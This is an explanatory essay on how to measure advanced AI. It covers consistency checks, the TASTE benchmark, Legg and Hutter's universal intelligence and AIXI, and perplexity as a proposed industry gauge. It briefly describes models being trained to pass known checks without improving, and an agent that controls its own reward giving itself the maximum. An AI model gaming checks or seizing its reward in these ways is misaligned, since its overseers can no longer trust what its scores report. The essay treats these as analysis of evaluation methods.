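Sometimes an answer can't be checked against an outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient. They won't prescribe it, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked. Fluri and colleagues describe a similar problem in the courts, where jailing a suspect makes it impossible to check a prediction that the suspect would commit another crime if released. A randomised experiment could show whether the drug works, but doctors would have to give some patients a treatment they think is worse.

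Outcomes also depend on what people allow a system to do. Manheim points out that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they obey the speed limit. They might be safer than people even at much higher speeds, but accident statistics from ordinary roads wouldn't show it.

### Consistency

Testers who can't wait for an outcome can look for contradictions. If a forecaster gives a football team a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it says 30 percent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we know this before anyone has kicked a ball. Fluri and colleagues express the general rule as

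*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), …)

Here *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to question *x*. *P* is a relation between the questions, such as "winning the Cup requires getting through the group stage", and *Q* is the relation that the correct answers must then have. A contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. If a system gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of not happening, the forecasts add up to 120 percent instead of 100, so at least one is off by 10 points or more.

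The first test of the method used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change how good it is, so the rating shouldn't change either. Among 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could force checkmate.

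A beginner can see that something is wrong in these cases, although Leela would beat the beginner every time. But such mistakes get harder to find as the engine gets better. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Language models did much worse in 2023. The researchers asked GPT-4 for forecasts about the distant future and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told the model to write the opposite question first and answer both together, to see whether improving one kind of consistency would improve others.

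| Check | Strong violations, original | Strong violations, with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for two events should obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B. The instruction mostly fixed the problem it targeted but did not fix the others. The increases in the other two rows are small enough to be chance, but the result suggests that developers could train a model to pass the known checks without making its forecasts any more coherent.

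In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. A grader can tell that at least one of the two decisions in each of these cases is wrong without knowing the right decision for either.

A system can pass every consistency check and still be useless. For example, a forecaster that answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question passes all three checks in the table. Consistency therefore can't rank systems by itself, and Fluri and colleagues found that it didn't necessarily match playing strength across chess engines of different designs. It may still be useful as a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how much money a gambler could make from a forecaster's contradictions.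 If the forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance, the gambler can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, pay out at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the answers were known. That correlation could disappear if developers started training forecasters for consistency.

### An exam for humans

*Measuring ASI*, a 2026 essay, proposes letting the machine test people. The machine must write questions that human experts can't answer, even with search engines, software and other AI models. It must also have the answers, and people must be able to verify them easily once they see them. According to the essay, any system that can write such a test "is obviously an ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

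The essay tried the task on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini wrote a 20-word sentence and asked people to work it out from the first letters, the total Scrabble score and the sum of the characters' computer codes. Claude listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but when it checked them, the first word broke the rule.

Gemini's puzzle is hard only because Gemini chose the sentence and nobody else knows it, just as a stranger would struggle to say what you have in your pocket. A more serious example comes from cryptography, where a computer can quickly multiply two enormous prime numbers and perhaps nobody else can recover them from the product. The author therefore also required that the machine be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader suggested enforcing this in practice by giving the test to a different AI system or a fresh copy of the same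 one.

With that addition, the proposal is sound, but it sets too low a bar for superintelligence. An AI system that proves an open conjecture in Lean meets the conditions, since people couldn't answer the question but can verify the answer. The conjecture by Brian and Larson would qualify, but solving one moderately interesting problem hardly shows that a system surpasses people in virtually all domains. The exam also gives no score. To compare two systems that both pass, someone would have to decide which asked the harder questions, even though nobody could answer either set.

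### Research judgement

Scientists have to decide which experiments are worth running. Testers can't grade this decision through a contest with an opponent or a formal proof, and its outcome may take years to appear, so they have gone back to experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. On these 92 pairs, other researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion agreed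 with the label an estimated 77 percent of the time.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the models, with 60 percent. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would do that well about one time in 26. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so if all of them had guessed, the chance that at least one would reach 60 percent was about even. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort, which is some evidence of real skill. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, and her *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two other newer models scored near chance.

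A model that guessed at random would agree with the experts half the time. One that reliably agreed less often would have to be detecting what the experts care about and choosing the opposite, which would still show some ability. But a single score of 45 percent is weak evidence of this, because a guesser scores that low or lower about one time in six.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that the experts' labels are right with probability *q* and the model with probability *m*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

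agreement = *qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)

| Labels that are right | Model's choices that are right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

A score of 60 percent could come from perfect experts and a poor model, or the reverse. Swapping *q* and *m* doesn't change the formula, so agreement alone can't show which side made the mistakes.

Agreement among the experts is weaker evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. If two equally reliable researchers make unrelated mistakes, 77 percent agreement means that each is right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect model would then also score about 87 percent, and a model that scored 60 percent would be right only about 64 percent of the time. But these researchers' mistakes are probably related, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre and had no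 doubt read many of the same papers. If they share a false belief about which techniques work, they will agree, and a model without that belief will lose marks. Filtering for confident labels can't remove such an error, because people can be confident about a mistake they share. It may also remove the difficult pairs where a better judge would help most.

The comparison with people has another problem. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements with each other. A co-author replied that it might be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

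A consistency check can reveal models' mistakes without relying on the experts' labels. When the testers swapped the order of two proposals, some models' estimates of which was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. The order has nothing to do with quality, so these models were making mistakes whatever the experts thought. The models that changed most also tended to agree least with the experts, which is evidence that at least some of the disagreement came from the models' errors.

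The researchers disagreed with each other for several reasons. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, they expected different experimental results, such as how well a technique would generalise, and running the experiment could show who was right. In 21 percent, they differed over how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility. No experiment would settle that, and there may be no fact about which side was wrong.

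Other tests of research judgement use results instead of the labels. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gain citations. This requires no one's opinion of the papers, but citations also reflect fashion and fame, and *TastyBench* itself says they may be a flawed substitute for quality.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results instead. A model designs experiments for a given problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The score compares how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much has twice the "experimental taste". On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because nobody had to approve of its choices, the model could outperform the experts even if they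 didn't see why a particular experiment was a good idea.

But Sherburn's test gives the model a problem and a way to score progress. Choosing between research proposals means deciding which problems are worth working on, and testing those decisions by their results would be slow. The proposals in TASTE are modelled on projects that take one or two researchers four months and allow $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 on those terms would take 17 to 33 person-years and cost up to $3 million in computing. People would then have to judge which results mattered, and for research meant to prevent a future disaster, they might have to do so without ever seeing the disaster.

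## Scoring an agent across all computable tasks

An experiment or a proof checker can replace human graders, but people still choose the problems and decide how much each one counts. To avoid both choices, a measure would have to include every possible task and weight them by one fixed rule. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure by turning their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that covers every task a computer could pose.

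### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formula, an *agent* interacts with an *environment* in rounds. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be a program, a chimpanzee or a person pressing buttons, because only its choices count, not how it arrives at them.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses whether none, one or two will land heads, sees the result, and gets a reward if it guessed correctly. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so an agent that always guesses one head can expect to earn 0.5 in total, while one that always guesses two can expect 0.25. This expected total is the agent's *value* in that environment. If the coins were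 biased, a good agent would notice and change its guess.

Rewards take the place of instructions. You can't explain a trick to a dog, but you can give it a treat when it does the right thing. Similarly, an agent that seeks reward has to find out what is rewarded, whether that is winning a game or solving a puzzle.

When rewards are added up, which agent scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but from round 641 onwards the explorer is ahead. To avoid picking a cut-off, Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, so the rewards must eventually dwindle or stop. Some environments give their rewards early and others late, and a good agent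 has to cope with both.

The measure includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result. Legg and Hutter know of no law of physics that a computer couldn't simulate in this sense, so the measure should include a good approximation of our world.

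### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. For a string, this is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the list of digits can produce them.

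Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024, and one of 11 bits has half that. The *universal intelligence* of an agent *π* is its value in each environment *μ*, multiplied by the weight and added up over the set *E* of all the environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected reward in it. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.2 in the first and 1.0 in the second, for a score of 0.2/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.081. Agent Y earns 0.6 in the first and nothing in the second, for a score of 0.6/4 = 0.15. X earned twice as much in total, but Y scores higher because it did better in the simpler environment.

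The reason for favouring simplicity is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already reward people for using it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and it gives 58 as its fifth. We consider 10 the intelligent answer only because its rule is simpler. An agent that reasons this way will do best on average if simple environments carry more weight.

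An intelligent agent can still be unlucky. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Such cases have little effect on the total score, because a game with a trap in round 13 takes a longer program than the same game without one, and so gets less weight.

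A complex environment can be easy. If an environment is extremely complex but always gives the maximum reward, an agent that does nothing will score as well as any other. Because the weights depend only on complexity, a hard environment can have a higher weight than an easy one.

### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Legg and Hutter couldn't calculate any agent's score, but they could rank some simple agents by reasoning about them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels at chess, which has a small weight, and fails in nearly everything else, including environments where a child would easily see what to do. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which action tends to bring reward after each observation.

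The learner improves if it also remembers its previous action, since some environments give a reward only for doing the opposite of that action. It improves again if it looks two rounds ahead. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then receive a larger one for sliding down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rarely climb.

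AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in. It starts with the weights in the formula, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Suppose again that only the environments of 2 and 5 bits exist, and that both fit AIXI's observations so far equally well. The simpler one has eight times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 8/9. Going left would earn 0.3 in the simpler environment and nothing in the more complex one, while going right would earn nothing in the simpler environment and 1.0 in the more complex one. The expected rewards are 0.27 for left and 0.11 for right, so AIXI goes left. If it then observes something that is 16 times as likely in the more complex environment as in the simpler one, the more complex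 environment becomes twice as likely as the simpler one, and AIXI goes right.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, meaning that no agent has a higher weighted average reward across environments. Genewein and colleagues point out that it still doesn't earn the most in every environment. They add that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is either between AIXI and the way developers build and train a language model, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

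Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a 100-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of them may run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will stop. You may find a shorter program by running them for longer, but you can never be sure that it is the shortest. Even if complexity were computable, considering every possible future would take far too long.

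Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could exploit, even though no finite number of checks can establish that a sequence is random. If they called a sequence random whenever it passed a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined by a fixed set of tasks, someone could build an unintelligent agent that passed them all.

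AIXI also can't properly consider a world that contains another AIXI, because such a world isn't computable and AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent extension of the theory that lets such agents reason about each other.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its programming language. Sorting a list takes a few characters in one language and a page in another. Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that determines what each program does. In the example with two environments, a different reference machine could make the simpler environment the more complex one.

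| Agent | Earns in the first environment | Earns in the second | Score if the complexities are 2 and 5 | Score if they are 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.256 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.019 |

Neither agent has changed, but X now beats Y by a factor of nearly 14.

Mathematicians often regard the choice of machine as harmless, because a fixed program can translate from one machine to another. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to any complexity, which hardly matters for something that takes a billion bits to describe. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2<sup>100</sup>, a 31-digit number. Those 100 bits are also largest relative to the complexity of simple environments, which count the most.

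Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can put AIXI, Hutter's own theoretical agent, near the bottom of the scale. Given the first action of an AIXI based on any machine, one can define a new machine that puts 99 percent of the weight on a single environment. In that environment, this first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other leads to the maximum forever. On the new measure, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99.

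They also constructed machines that favour any chosen computable behaviour, including doing nothing. On a machine that favours doing nothing, most of the weight belongs to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent does nothing, and gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Doing nothing then scores almost as high as any behaviour can. An AIXI that starts out with these weights will do nothing, unless the reward it expects from doing nothing is already very low. It will never discover that acting doesn't lead to zero reward forever, because it would have to act to find out.

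Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, never doing worse and sometimes doing better. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one forever and the other never once their actions diverge. A dominant agent would score higher on every machine, but since there is none, the ranking of any two such agents depends on the weights.

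Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" to use in choosing a better one. One attempt looked at how easily each machine can simulate the others and sought a stable average over all of them, but no such average exists. Another proposal allows only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this requires choosing the standard machine first. Requiring a short translator also gives little protection against bad machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that if AIXI keeps to the favoured behaviour whenever it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward, the bad machine can run any program for the good one with only about 7 extra bits.

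Another defence, from Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), is that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score high on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments. Practice would help an agent whose only problem was an unlucky first move, but it would do little for an AIXI that expects endless punishment for leaving its routine, because the agent would stick to that routine while practising.

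These results show that Legg and Hutter's formula gives a different measure of universal intelligence for each reference machine, because choosing the machine sets the weights on the tasks. An ordinary benchmark index also depends on its weights. The formula remains useful because it replaces thousands of separate decisions about tasks with a single decision that everyone can see, but that decision can still determine which agent scores highest.

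### Rewards, simplicity and irrelevant tasks

Critics have also objected to the use of reward as the only goal, since outside a laboratory nobody hands out points and people pursue goals of their own. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is somebody's interpretation of what happens in the world, and that a more accurate version would add a separate system to assign it. An agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. An examiner can prevent this in a test by controlling the reward. But the score still depends on motivation as well as ability, so a brilliant person who finds the game tedious and presses buttons at random will score as low as someone who can't work it out.

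Legg and Hutter also ignore how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in an enormous table, much like the one in Maudlin's example. Legg and Hutter would accept such a machine as intelligent if it worked in enough environments, and Leike and Hutter proved that a table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by storing what AIXI would do in a long enough opening stretch. The amount of computing an agent uses doesn't affect its score either. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, would disagree.

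In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that the world contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, or individuals and nations. In machine learning, the case for simple hypotheses rests on practical advantages, such as better predictions on new data, and doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

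Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the formula. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, and a short program can produce a very complicated world, so galaxies are no evidence against short programs. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, so if all the weights add up to a finite total, the environments beyond a certain complexity must together have very little weight. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each added bit, or giving a 10-bit environment more weight than a 20-bit one. Dominitz and Manski's objection stands on those points, and their complaint about vagueness still applies to the choice of machine.

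Another objection is that the measure gives most of its weight to tasks nobody cares about. Suppose the rules of chess and a competent opponent take 1,000 bits to describe. A 10-bit environment, perhaps one that rewards pressing the same button every time, would get 2<sup>990</sup> times the weight. An agent could become the best chess player, doctor and engineer in the world without noticeably changing its score, except through any general ability it gained in the process.

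As a remedy, Legg and Veness suggest a machine with three-dimensional space and physics built in, so that the tasks we meet in real life would have short programs and large weights. Simpler machines already favor some tasks in this way. One that resembles the programming language Lisp makes tasks about lists simple, and one that resembles Prolog does the same for tasks about logical rules. The more elaborate machine would be hard to develop, and its developers would have to decide which features of the world to include, which would bring back many of the choices that the formula was meant to avoid.

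### Turning the formula into a test

The first usable test based on these ideas came before the formula. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised the C-test, in which people continue letter series of known complexity. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two series and continues with g. People's results correlated highly with their IQ scores. But in 2003 others showed that fairly simple programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ questions, so a test of this type couldn't measure intelligence in every kind of system.

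Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, therefore proposed a test with rewards and actions. They wanted it to work for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an *anytime* test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, with longer tests giving more accurate ones. The test adapts to the test-taker, so a slow learner doesn't spend the whole session on problems it can't solve, or a fast learner on trivial ones. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

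Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for about a billion steps has a complexity of 50, and so does a 40-bit program that runs for about a thousand. A computer can calculate this variant because, once it has found a program with a complexity of 50, it can stop running any other program whose complexity passes 50.

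Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol, and using each one as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to come up, by the same factor as in the formula, so a plain average over the sample has approximately the right weights. Their reference machine was based on BF, a programming language with eight commands, to which they added a command for random numbers. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each environment twice, once with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

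They tested agents on up to 10,000 such programs. Several of the agents were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The most advanced agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by building a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. In trials of 100,000 rounds the agents finished in the expected order, from the random agent at zero, through the versions of Q-learning, to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost first place because it learned more slowly, but the others kept their order. The ranking therefore depends partly on the length of the trial, which the examiner chooses.

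Legg and Veness changed details of the machine, such as how many symbols it could use, and got similar results. This is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than Leike and Hutter's examples suggest. But these were small changes to one machine, and all the agents were fairly simple. Legg and Veness also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected. That is a sensible first check, but it can't be used for systems whose order nobody knows beforehand.

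### People against a simple learning program

Legg and Hutter thought in 2007 that people's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a test based on the anytime proposal to compare 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department with a Q-learning program. Each person played seven games on screen, with three to nine coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the squares in a repeating pattern. Good left rewards where it went and Evil left penalties, but their symbols didn't reveal which was which. Players had between 20 and 80 moves per game to work out the pattern and follow Good. The program played the same games without the graphics.

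Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference far from statistically significant. The published statistics are compatible with anything from people being better by about 0.05 to people being worse by about 0.09. Both scored lower on more complex patterns, though the relationship was weaker for people.

Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and used the best. They had also simplified the games considerably, so that Good and Evil never reacted to the player and players could see the whole board. Legg and Veness consider tests of this type too far from the original formula, because the environments come from a small family of random patterns instead of from all possible programs. They suspect that algorithms handle such patterns better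 than people do.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test wasn't general enough. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they reasoned that the scores couldn't reflect the real difference between it and people. They attributed much of the problem to the distribution of environments, which favours very simple patterns and excludes rich interaction. They argued that a better distribution would give more weight to social abilities and to building up knowledge over time.

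This conclusion is probably right, but it undermines the claim that the test is universal. The researchers rejected the result because it conflicted with their belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If they can reject a test for that reason, they are judging tests by a human standard, even though no human ability appears in the formula. They could instead accept the result and say that people are only about as good as Q-learning at finding short patterns within a few dozen moves. That may be true, but hardly anyone would call it a measurement of general intelligence. If researchers keep changing the environments until people score higher, they can't learn from the test whether people are more intelligent.

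Insa-Cabrera and colleagues hoped that such experiments would grow into a new discipline, which they suggested calling *universal psychometrics*. The following year, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that some earlier attempts to derive tests from formal definitions had not produced universal tests. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) studied social ability by putting several learning programs of different quality into the same environment to cooperate or compete. This makes the tasks richer, but an agent's score then depends on the other agents in the environment, much as a chess rating depends on the opponents.

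### Restricting the tasks to what interests people

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, which still relies on universal intelligence but describes its use of the measure as "not literal". The report doesn't score any system. It uses the formula to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum from today's systems to AIXI, with AGI and superintelligence somewhere along the way. This use requires a large gap between AGI and superintelligence, but not an exact threshold for either.

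Genewein and colleagues also discuss the complaint that an average over all computable worlds isn't relevant to AI in our world. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of "current and future human interest". Dropping all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A softer option would be to keep every task but give more weight to those people are likely to care about.

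Either version would make the measure more relevant, but would also bring back one form of the human standard, because people's interests would determine the tasks and their weights. Neither would require the other two forms, human graders and scores relative to people. But someone would have to estimate what people will care about in the future. A list of tasks from 1900 would have left out programming computers, and one from today would leave out any problem that people will care about only after a machine has shown them it exists.

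## Prediction and compression as measures without human test-takers

AIXI chooses its actions by predicting what each environment will do next. Nobody can run AIXI, but prediction by itself is easy to measure because the tester can compare a system's predictions with the actual data. No person has to take the test or mark the answers. AI companies have long tracked language models this way, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed prediction as a common measure for the industry.

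### Why predicting is compressing

Suppose a weather station sends one report a day: sun, cloud, rain or fog. It could use two bits for each report. But if half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth foggy, it can send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for fog, and the average report takes only 1.75 bits. The best length for each code depends on the probability of the report:

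length in bits = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability)

A better forecaster makes the messages shorter. If it gives sun a 90 percent chance today, a report of sun needs only 0.15 bits. (Coding methods can spread fractions of a bit over a long message.) The receiver runs the same forecasting program, so both sides know which code applies each day. Conversely, a code that uses three bits for rain implies a probability of one in eight. A good predictor can therefore be used as a good compressor, and vice versa.

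To compress data well, a system has to find the patterns in it. A list of all the eclipses of the past thousand years fills many pages, but someone who knows how the earth and moon move can store a few starting positions and calculate the eclipses from them.

A program could score well just by containing the list already. Testers can prevent this by adding the program's length to the total, or by using data that wasn't used to build the program.

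### Pretraining loss and perplexity

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. This stage is called pretraining, and its product is the base model. The *pretraining loss* is the model's average surprise on text kept out of its training:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its surprises are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and its loss is 1.07.

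Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, in this case 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Raschka describes OpenAI's figures as natural logarithms, so losses of 0.99 and 0.76 mean perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. (With base-2 logarithms, they would be 2.0 and 1.7.) In bits, the two losses are 1.43 and 1.10 per token, so the second model could compress the same file to 23 percent fewer bits than the first.

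The formula also gives the lowest expected loss when a model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose one token has a 70 percent chance of coming next and a single alternative has the other 30 percent. A model that assigns those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 90 and 10 percent has an expected loss of 0.76.

### People as predictors

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and other AI safety researchers compared people with language models at predicting the next token of a text. In one experiment, people guessed the token. In another, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate human perplexity. People did consistently worse than even a relatively small version of GPT-3.

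Some people concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 had arguably passed human intelligence already, and that we hadn't noticed because we test models only on the words that matter to us. Many people can predict the last word of "On Friday my sister flew to Lima, the capital of Peru." But the loss counts every token equally, including "Friday" after "On" and "sister" after "my", and a model estimates how often each of these occurs much more precisely than people do.

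The experiments are good evidence that people are worse than the small version of GPT-3 at predicting tokens, a task hardly anyone practises. But that model was bad at nearly everything else, so the result is poor evidence about intelligence in general. Comparing language models with each other makes more sense, since they were all trained for the same task.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a base model's loss measures progress in the process that produces the intelligence.

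The test data are source code from OpenAI's internal codebase, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which Pachocki links to fluent conversation. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

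He assigned these abilities to points on the scale after the models had shown them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Similarly, before anyone knew the boiling points of different liquids, a thermometer could show that one pot was hotter than another but not what would happen at 100 degrees. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also too vague to test the scale, because almost any impressive result would fit it.

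Pachocki wants companies to use the measure to control their pace. Each would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September for companies to slow down together, and KIberblick presents Pachocki's proposal as a way to measure that pace.

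### The steeper fall in 2026

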